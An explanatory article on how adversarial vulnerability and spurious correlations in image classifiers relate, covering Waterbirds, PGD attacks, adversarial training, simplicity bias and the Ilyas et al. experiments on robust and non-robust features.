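# Adversarial vulnerability and spurious correlations: how they are linked and what the link means for trusting deployed classifiers

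## What are spurious correlations and adversarial examples?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for an X-ray. Most classifiers for images and text are neural networks, which engineers fit to labelled examples instead of writing the decision rule by hand. They have two well-known weaknesses. They may rely on a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that occurs with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes it right, such as a marker that one hospital leaves on its X-rays. They may also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly to notice, so that the classifier gets them wrong.

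### Features and standard training

A feature is anything a classifier can compute from an input and use in its decision. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define it as a function from the input to a number: an image goes in, and out comes, for instance, a measure of how furry the animal looks. In their simplified model a two-way classifier multiplies each feature f(x) by a weight w, adds everything up together with a constant b, and answers according to the sign of the total:

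C(x) = sign( b + Σ w·f(x) )

A deep network computes its features in its earlier layers, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of this kind.

Training sets the weights and everything else adjustable in the network, which together go by the letter θ. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the θ that makes the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ L(θ, x, y)

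The loss L grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label y. Training with this formula gives weight to a feature if it predicts the label on the training examples. The formula has no term for whether the feature is related to what the label means or how easily someone could tamper with it.

### Waterbirds

The usual example of a spurious correlation comes from Waterbirds, an artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as albatrosses, puffins and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, while the rest are on the opposite background.

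The shape of the bird is a core feature, which means that it determines the label in every setting. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) describe the label as conditionally independent of the spurious features given the core features. For example, once you know that the bird is an albatross, the ocean behind it adds no information about whether it is a waterbird.

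Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups of very unequal size. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the training images, waterbirds on water 22%, landbirds on water 4% and waterbirds on land 1%, according to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026). The last group has 56 of the 4,795 images. A classifier that looked only at the background would score 95% on data with these proportions. Sagawa and colleagues therefore balanced the test images so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The same classifier would score 50% on those images.

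A difference like this, between the data a classifier trained on and the data it meets in use, is a distribution shift. Waterbirds isolates one sort of shift, in which the birds and the scenery stay the same and only the pairing changes. The measure that goes with it is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy(g)

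After standard training, ResNet50, a widely used image network, had an accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average was high despite this failure because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data. A group with 1% of the weight can have an error rate of 40% and lower the average by less than half a point. Checking accuracy on the training data would not have revealed the problem either, since the network labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land.

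Newer models have the same problem. CLIP and SigLIP 2 match pictures with text, so they can classify the birds in Waterbirds without training on it, by choosing the description that better fits each picture. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports average accuracy of 74.5% for CLIP and 72.4% for SigLIP 2, but worst-group accuracy of only 51.3% and 50.9%, which is about chance for a two-way choice. Neither model had seen the skewed training set, so the association presumably came from their earlier training on captioned images. Zaazou and Thomas then raised worst-group accuracy above 90% by training the models further on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, but this method only helps people who already suspect that the background is the problem.

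The benchmark labels three landbird species as waterbirds, an error that matters when scores are close. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) cites this error as the reason for a puzzling result, in which two methods did better on a deliberately shifted version of the dataset than on the original.

Statisticians use "spurious" more broadly, for any correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon explains why they are correlated. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the correlation is stable and could be useful. For a classifier, the harm comes when the correlation changes, so a narrower sense of "spurious" is more relevant. Ye, Zheng and colleagues use it in their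 survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), where they call features spurious because their link to the label tends to change when real-world data shift.

### Adversarial examples

In the second weakness the input itself changes. An attacker takes an ordinary input x, adds a change δ, and submits x + δ. The change has to stay small:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Three norms are common. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel value by 3 steps, another by 4, and leaves the rest alone. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes, 7. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old and new images, √(9 + 16) = 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 4.

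The choice of norm affects how an attacker distributes changes across an image. Under ℓ1 or ℓ2, changing one pixel leaves less of the budget for the others. The ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can change all of them by the maximum amount. A common budget for images is ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets every colour value change by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. People rarely notice a change of that size.

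To find a δ that works, attackers usually follow the classifier's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside, and repeats this many times, often from several random starting points.

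Robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker can modify every test input within a stated budget. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) measured it on five medical image datasets with AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, at ε = 4/255. The accuracy of networks from standard training fell to 0.04% or less, including on PathMNIST, where such a network had scored 88.55% before the attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, because an attack can miss a harmful δ that exists.

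The most widely used defence changes the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each training example with the worst loss an attacker could cause on it:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change to x that raises the loss most for the current θ. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered inputs. In practice the two alternate. The training program runs PGD on a small batch of examples, updates θ to lower the loss on the altered examples, and moves on to the next batch. This is called adversarial training. Mouton and colleagues used a variant of it to raise robust accuracy on their medical images to between 57% and 74%.

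Sagawa and colleagues proposed an objective of the same form to counter spurious correlations. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. In adversarial training, the worst case is the most damaging small change to each image, while in group DRO it is the worst of a few groups of unaltered images. Someone must define these groups beforehand.

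Since PGD can miss the worst δ, adversarial training alone does not prove that a classifier will resist attacks nobody has tried. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change of size at most ε, measured in a stated norm, will alter the classifier's answer on a given input. It covers every possible attack within that limit but does not cover changes outside it.

### Spurious and non-robust features

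A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but a small permitted change to the input can make it predict the wrong label. Spurious features are defined differently, but some of the literature treats the two terms as synonyms. For example, *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, refers to "non-robust features, a.k.a. spurious features". Treating the terms as synonyms causes much confusion about how adversarial vulnerability is related to spurious correlations.

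Ilyas and colleagues write the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that the feature correlates with the correct label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker adds to each input the permitted perturbation δ that lowers y·f(x + δ) the most. A useful feature is non-robust if this attack makes the average negative.

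Both averages are taken over the same distribution of data, so the definition does not depend on whether the feature would still predict the label at another hospital, or in a forest instead of on a beach. Testing whether a feature is spurious, by contrast, requires a second setting in which to check its link to the label, but no attacker. A feature can therefore have either property, both or neither.

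| | Robust: a small change cannot reverse it | Non-robust: a small change can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Core: determines the label in every setting** | The shape of the bird | The fine texture of its plumage |
| **Spurious: predicts the label only in some settings** | The water or forest behind the bird | Faint traces of JPEG compression or of the camera |

The background is the clearest example of a spurious but robust feature. Turning an ocean into a bamboo forest means changing most of the picture by far more than four steps per colour value. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) offers a natural example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It used an adversarially trained network to search for spurious features and found that the bird feeder was a feature for the class "hummingbird". Standard networks shared the spurious features it found. Adversarial training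 evidently leaves some spurious features in place. However, the table sorts properties of the picture, and a change too small to remove the water may still alter the number that a particular network computes to represent "water".

Compression traces are both spurious and non-robust. JPEG compression and the camera itself both leave slight marks in a photograph's pixels. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 networks that turn images into numerical summaries, and found that details of the compression and camera could be recovered from the summaries well above chance, even where the marks are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) investigated where this sensitivity comes from by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varying how often the class's images received it. The stronger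 the link between class and setting, the more the trained network's predictions depended on compression. When the link was strong, the network's accuracy fell on the original test images and rose on test images compressed according to the same scheme.

Something similar also happens by accident. In GenImage, a dataset for training detectors of AI-generated pictures, the real photographs are JPEG-compressed and the generated ones are not. According to *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), a detector trained on part of GenImage recognised real photographs better the more heavily the experimenters compressed them, so it had partly learned to detect JPEG compression. Saving an image again is enough to alter its compression traces. This is a small change by any ordinary standard, though it is not an attack with a measured ε.

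Plumage is the least certain entry. Texture can be a core feature, and *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021) identifies ImageNet classes for which it is a more important clue than shape. The evidence that texture is fragile is indirect. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) and *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) both report that adversarially trained networks depend less on texture and more on shape than standard ones, as one would expect if small changes disrupt texture more easily. Researchers dispute how much standard networks depend on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and concluded that these networks use mainly local shape. None of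 these studies tested bird plumage specifically.

A feature's place in the table also depends on the ε people choose and the settings in which they intend to use the classifier. With a large enough ε, the background becomes non-robust too. A feature counts as spurious only relative to the intended settings.

Spurious correlations and adversarial examples are distinct notions, but the two weaknesses might have a common origin. Ye and colleagues name reliance on spurious correlations as a major cause of both adversarial examples and failures under distribution shift, and *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) postulates that features such as backgrounds and colours may make networks vulnerable to attack. Moayeri and colleagues call claims of this kind incomplete, because they found that a spurious correlation in the training data can improve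 robustness to attack, provided that it still holds in the test data. They also found that adversarial training made classifiers depend more on backgrounds. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which training on attacked data instead reduces reliance on the spurious feature. These findings leave open whether both weaknesses have the same cause and whether fixing one would fix the other.

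## Why does training for accuracy produce both weaknesses?

The argument for a common cause starts from the training objective, which rewards using any pattern that predicts the label, even one that is unstable across settings, easy to alter, or both. If a network relies on patterns with both weaknesses, a new environment and an attacker can cause the same errors.

### One model for both failures

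Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a model simple enough to check this reasoning by hand. They used it to study attacks, but it works just as well for spurious correlations. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y the other 5%. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, so each is slightly correlated with the label. In a bird classifier, x₁ could be the output of a shape detector that is wrong on 5% of pictures, and the weak features could be faint tints that happen to go with each kind of bird.

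With d = 100 and η = 0.3, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 62% of the time. Averaging all 100 keeps the mean at 0.3y but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√100 = 0.1, which puts the mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The average so formed matches the label's sign with probability Φ(3), or about 99.9%, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Together, the tints therefore predict the label more accurately than the shape does.

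An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6, an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η, can shift each weak feature 0.6 away from the label, which turns N(0.3y, 1) into N(−0.3y, 1). The average is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same budget can only move x₁ from 1 to 0.4, or from −1 to −0.4, so its sign doesn't change.

Suppose instead that nobody attacks, but someone uses the classifier where the tints go with the opposite kind of bird. The weak features there come from N(−0.3y, 1), the same distribution the attacker produced, so accuracy is again about 0.1%.

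| Classifier | Ordinary inputs | Attack with ε = 0.6 | Weak correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 100 weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Most accurate combination of all 101 features | 99.95% | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| x₁ alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Adding x₁ to the weak features hardly helps, because a hundred of them outweigh it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this problem. If a classifier errs on a share δ of ordinary inputs, its robust accuracy is at most δ·p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of x₁. In this example the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

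The factor of 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. The attack gives a waterbird the tints of a landbird. In 95% of cases the waterbird's x₁ is still correct, and the bird then looks identical to an unattacked landbird whose x₁ is wrong, as it is for 5% of landbirds. A classifier has to give both birds the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy that the classifier loses can therefore add at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

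The more weak features there are, the smaller the perturbation an attacker needs. With 10,000 of them, η = 0.03 is enough for the same 99.9% accuracy, and the required ε falls from 0.6 to 0.06, which is small next to a core feature of size 1.

The model shows that one training objective can cause both failures, but not that this happens in real networks, because it assumes that the unstable features are also the fragile ones. The ocean behind a waterbird is unstable but not fragile, so in that case an attacker cannot imitate the shift. Ilyas and colleagues used deliberately mislabelled images to test a separate question, whether attacks on real image classifiers exploit weak but genuine patterns.

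The model also assumes that the core feature, x₁, is sometimes wrong. If it were always right, a classifier that used it alone would score 100% in every column, and there would be no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed no classifier could be both very accurate and robust. They add that networks might rely on fragile features even where such a classifier exists.

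In a small check of their own on real data, they trained linear classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and as they added more pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell. This matches the model, although with limited data some of the weight on weak pixels may reflect noise.

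### Simplicity bias

In the model above, training finds a classifier close to the most accurate one available, and that classifier is fragile. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied data on which a network could be both accurate and robust, and found that standard training still produced a fragile one. They attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to use the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones. In their example of telling swans from bears, colour is a simple cue that fails on polar bears, while shape works nearly always but requires a more complicated rule.

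One way to measure how simple a feature is is to count the straight pieces its decision boundary needs. In a linear feature, the positive examples lie on one side of zero and the negative ones on the other, so one cut separates them. In a slab feature, the two classes occupy alternating bands along a line, so five bands need four cuts and seven need six. Both kinds of feature can predict the label perfectly.

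Shah and colleagues proved a theorem for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of adjustable units between input and output, trained on data with one linear feature, one slab feature with three bands, and many coordinates of noise. Each feature alone determined the label. A network with the widest safety margin would use both equally, but after training, the weights on the linear feature were larger than those on the slab feature by a factor that grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. The slab weights had barely moved from their random starting values.

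For larger networks, Shah and colleagues used a randomisation test, which replaces one feature's value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random and leaves everything else unchanged. The network depended on that feature if accuracy drops to chance, and ignored it if accuracy doesn't change. On data with one linear feature and 49 five-band slab features, randomising the linear feature reduced several kinds of network to chance, while randomising all 49 slab features at once had no effect. The result was the same with 249 complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so they were able to learn them.

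The best-known version of the experiment uses MNIST-CIFAR, a set of images that each have a handwritten digit on top and a small photograph from CIFAR-10 underneath. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck. GoogLeNet, an image network, told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Yet when GoogLeNet and three other image networks trained on the combined images, they used only the digits. Swapping the photographs at random did not change their predictions, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

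If a network relies only on the simplest feature and that feature is spurious, it makes errors when the correlation breaks under distribution shift. Shah and colleagues assume, as a hypothesis, that spurious features tend to be simple.

A classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on its margin, the smallest distance from any example to the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier uses 50 features equally, and an attacker has to move all of them by the same amount to change its answer. In the ℓ2 norm, this change is √50, or about 7, times as large as moving one feature by that amount. A network that uses only one feature lacks this protection. Shah and colleagues confirmed the effect with universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on most inputs. On MNIST-CIFAR, 99.3% of the perturbation they found for DenseNet121 was in the digit half. Different networks trained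 on the slab data also had nearly the same universal perturbation, as expected if they all used the same feature.

Simplicity bias can also reduce ordinary accuracy. In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the correct label 95% of the time, and 49 seven-band slab features predicted it every time. Networks trained on this dataset scored about 95%, although networks of the same sizes reached 100% without the linear feature. Trying 180 combinations of training settings did not help.

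This is compatible with the model of Tsipras and colleagues, although it looks like the opposite. In that model, the most accurate classifiers override a feature that is right 95% of the time by averaging 100 weak features. That average is a linear rule and therefore simple in Shah and colleagues' sense. Together, the two results show that training rewards predictive patterns that the network can learn quickly, rather than every predictive pattern, so the network may not use a more accurate pattern that takes longer to learn.

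Ensembles, which combine the decisions of separately trained networks, are a common remedy that did not eliminate the bias toward simple features. They helped when the data had several equally simple features, since different networks relied on different ones. They did not help when one noisy feature was simpler than the rest, because every network relied on it and made the same mistakes. With a linear feature that was right only 75% of the time, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy.

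Shah and colleagues tested adversarial training on data with ten five-band features and ten seven-band features. A classifier using all 20 could resist changes of up to about 0.62 in the ℓ2 norm, while one using only the simpler five-band features could resist changes of up to about 0.30. Sufficiently wide networks became robust to changes of up to 0.25, using only the simpler features. When the training used changes of 0.30 or more, it failed, and the networks did no better than chance.

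On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 raised robust accuracy from about 0% to between 98% and 99%, even though the networks relied on the digit alone and ignored the photograph both before and after. This weakens the case for simplicity bias as the shared cause, because relying on one simple feature cannot by itself explain why the networks were so easy to fool before adversarial training. How they used the digit must also have mattered.

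### Which shortcut does a network use?

Counting cuts works for artificial features but is little help in judging whether a lake is a simpler feature than a duck. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A feature may be more available because it covers many pixels or varies over a wide range.

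One experiment used generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often. Scaling up the shortcut made it more available, and with enough scaling, networks relied mainly on it. Deeper networks relied on it more. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create this bias toward the shortcut, which was nearly absent in networks without a nonlinear step between their layers.

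Their theory gives a rough rule for the balance. For a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero), and after several approximations, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a·μ

Here a is the scale of the feature and μ measures its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this rule, the less reliable feature dominates once its scale is about 1.24 times that of the more reliable one.

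Hermann and colleagues also tested the idea on Waterbirds images. They kept the bird's reliability as a predictor of the label at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the bird and background indicated different labels fell far more than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or taking away its colour raised accuracy on those images. Networks therefore seem to rely on backgrounds partly because backgrounds are big and colourful.

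Other work supports the idea that networks favour some cues regardless of how well those cues predict the label. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well, then tested them on images where the cues disagreed. With simple drawn shapes, three very different kinds of network all relied mostly on colour. With photographs of faces, they relied on ethnicity more than on gender, and on gender more than on age. None of these cues alone explained the predictions on faces, so the networks probably also used something unlabelled.

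Scimeca and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a rule, to explain the ranking. Many more settings of a network's weights produce a rule with a short description than a rule with a long one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. If so, part of the bias comes from the design of the network and not from gradient descent. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) describes supporting work by Teney and colleagues, who found that even networks with random weights, before any training, tend to compute simple functions.

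Two studies propose more concrete measures of what makes a cue easy. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that networks first learn the features that account for most of the variance in the raw data, such as colour in a set of tinted digits. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that in tasks where texture matters most, networks may rely on a few low-frequency components (the broad, smooth variations across an image), even though the many high-frequency components predict the label better.

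### Why the shortcut can persist

A network may not end up relying on the feature it learns first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out what happens later in training. The core rule in their model is XOR, or "exclusive or", which means the label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, agree or differ. Neither input predicts the label alone. A third input is spurious and equals the label in all but a minority share λ of examples.

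Early in training, the weights for the spurious input and the XOR rule grow at similar percentage rates, but the spurious weights have a large head start. The network soon uses the shortcut to classify the majority examples with growing confidence. As its loss on those examples approaches zero, so does the gradient that would have taught it the XOR rule. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with about as much data as a network needs to learn XOR without the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that spurious features gain a similar early lead in a different simplified model.

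LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem only covers extreme correlations, in which λ shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. In their simulations with a larger, fixed λ, the errors on the minority eventually pushed the network to learn XOR. It did so with a separate set of units and kept the shortcut in the others. For an idealised network with a single unit, they calculated that the core signal grows at the rate

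2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.28 when 5% of examples break the correlation, as in the Waterbirds training set, and 0.09 when 1% do. A few counterexamples can therefore be enough in principle, but the network takes longer to learn from them when there are fewer.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length for a rule is

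L + N·D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's imperfect predictions. Suppose a background rule has L = 100 and D = 0.3, while a shape rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0.1. The background rule gives the shorter description up to 4,500 examples, and the shape rule does after that.

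More data is not always better, though. A third rule might recognise each photographer's camera and adjust for that person's habits, with L = 10,000 and D = 0. Beyond 90,000 examples, this rule gives the shortest description, but it will fail on pictures from a new photographer. In this account, simplicity bias is harmful when the spurious feature is simple and protective when it is complicated.

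Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on digits with added colours and watermarks. As the training set grew, networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to watermarks in another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory covers only rules that use entirely separate features, but the networks mixed features and switched gradually.

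### How far this carries over to real data

Most of this evidence comes from data that researchers built to have one easy feature and one hard one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, came closer to ordinary practice. They first proved a more general version of Shah and colleagues' theorem for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If a single threshold on one feature separates the classes, and the features are independent within each class, such a network uses only that feature after training, however many complex ones are available.

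Morwani and colleagues then used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet to summarise each picture as 2,048 numbers, and trained a small network on those summaries. For Waterbirds, the small network depended almost entirely on three directions in this 2,048-dimensional space. Its accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.5% when they replaced everything outside those three directions with values from another image. A second network trained on what the first had ignored was also accurate, and combining the two increased resistance to random noise in the summaries. The experiment shows that networks leave useful information in real pictures unused, but not that the three directions represent the background. Random noise is also a much weaker test than an attack.

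The bias also seems less extreme on more realistic images. A network that used only the background would get almost every waterbird on land wrong, but the ResNet50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained correctly classified more than half of even its worst group, so it must have used the bird to some extent. Earlier training may be one reason. When Shah and colleagues took a network that already used the complex features and trained it further on data with a simple feature, its reliance on the complex features weakened but did not always disappear. Under Marty and colleagues' theory, that reliance might survive because a network that has already learned about shapes needs fewer extra bits to describe a rule based on them.

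Even MNIST-CIFAR may be more tractable than it first appeared. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited the dataset with a method based on a network's spectrum, which ranks the components of what the network has learned by strength. By treating the top-ranked components as the most important features, the method produced networks that did use the photographs.

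Several lines of evidence support the theory for spurious correlations, including experiments on Waterbirds and on photographs of faces. The evidence that the same bias causes adversarial examples is thinner. It comes mainly from Tsipras and colleagues' model and Shah and colleagues' constructed datasets. In one of those datasets, adversarial training made networks robust without changing the feature they relied on.

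## Do attacks exploit real patterns in the data or flaws in the network?

Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a dog so slightly that nobody notices, and a classifier then labels it "frog". The change may have added faint patterns that real photographs of frogs also contain, or it may have nothing to do with frogs and work only because of a flaw in how this network separates the classes. If attacks exploit real patterns, the network fails because it learned something predictive from its data, as it does when it relies on backgrounds. If they exploit flaws, a better-built network could resist them without giving up any useful information.

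### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues argued for real patterns. To their distinction between robust and non-robust features they add two numbers, ρ for how useful a feature is and γ for how useful it stays under attack. They scale each feature f so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is then ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ

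and γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

average of [ min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3. If an attacker can lower it by 0.1 on every image, the feature is still robustly useful, with γ = 0.2. If the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the average becomes −0.2 and the feature is non-robust.

Ilyas and colleagues also explained why a faint pattern can matter so much when classes follow normal distributions. If the features are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, one feature has mean y and standard deviation 0.5, and a fainter one has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. A classifier using either feature alone is right 97.7% of the time. The most accurate classifier using both gives them weights of 1/0.25 = 4 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40, and is right 99.8% of the time.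 Shifting the faint feature by 0.2 against the label cuts its accuracy to 50%, while the same shift in the other feature cuts it only to 99.5%.

### A training set of robust features

To test whether real images contain both sorts of feature, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one, they wanted only robust features to predict the label. Nobody can list such features by hand, so they used an adversarially trained network as a guide, assuming that it relies mostly on robust features.

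The procedure takes a training image x, such as a dog, and records g(x), the activity in the guide network's last layer before the output. It then takes another training image at random, whatever its label, and adjusts the pixels in 1,000 small steps to minimise

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

where x′ is the image under adjustment. The finished image gets the label "dog". The features that the guide network uses now have nearly the same values as in the dog photograph. The others still come largely from an unrelated image, so they no longer predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these rebuilt images in the standard way, without attacks, and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the guide.

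| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The budgets are in the ℓ2 norm, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a budget of 0.5 spread evenly changes each one by about 0.009, or a little over 2 steps on a 0-to-255 scale.

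Standard training therefore produced a partly robust network when the data contained mainly robust features. The control shows that rebuilding the images does not by itself make a network robust. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, add that this is evidence against blaming vulnerability on the training method or the network's design alone, since the same method and design produced a fragile network on one dataset and a fairly robust one on another.

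This robustness has limits. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks. At ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, robust accuracy was 18.9%, close to the original 21.9%. But when they rebuilt the images using a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and tested with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was only 3.5%. They concluded that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

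### Learning from wrong labels

To isolate the non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. They took each training image, such as a dog, and used PGD to change it by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, so that the network answered with the next class in a fixed order, in this case "frog".
3. They labelled the altered image "frog", although a person would still see an ordinary dog.
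4. They trained a new network on these images alone, and tested it on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the same procedure gave 64.4% accuracy.

The new network can learn correct labels from a training set that has none because, in each altered dog image, both the visible dog and the faint patterns that PGD added go with the label "frog". The network can learn from either. When it is later tested on an unaltered photograph of a frog, the visible animal favors the answer "horse", the label that frogs had in the training set. Only the faint patterns can favor "frog", and only if unaltered photographs of frogs contain them too. The network gave the label associated with the faint patterns on 43.7% of test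 images, the label associated with the visible object on 16.2%, and some other label on the rest.

A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this explanation. They attacked an adversarially trained network instead, and the small changes rarely altered its predictions, so they should have added few predictive patterns. A new network trained on those images was right only 5.8% of the time and predicted the next class 65.5% of the time.

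In a variant with a random target class for each image, accuracy was higher, at 63.3%, but robust features probably account for part of it. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can shift by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. The attack then shifts it 0.1 towards each image's label, and a new network can learn from that slight correlation. If the labels are swapped, the product of feature and label averages −0.9 after the attack, so anything a network learns from the feature is wrong. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with a linear classifier limited to ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on the real test images after training on the random-label set, but 6.8%, below chance, after training on the fixed-order set. The lower figure of 43.7%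 is therefore the better evidence for non-robust features.

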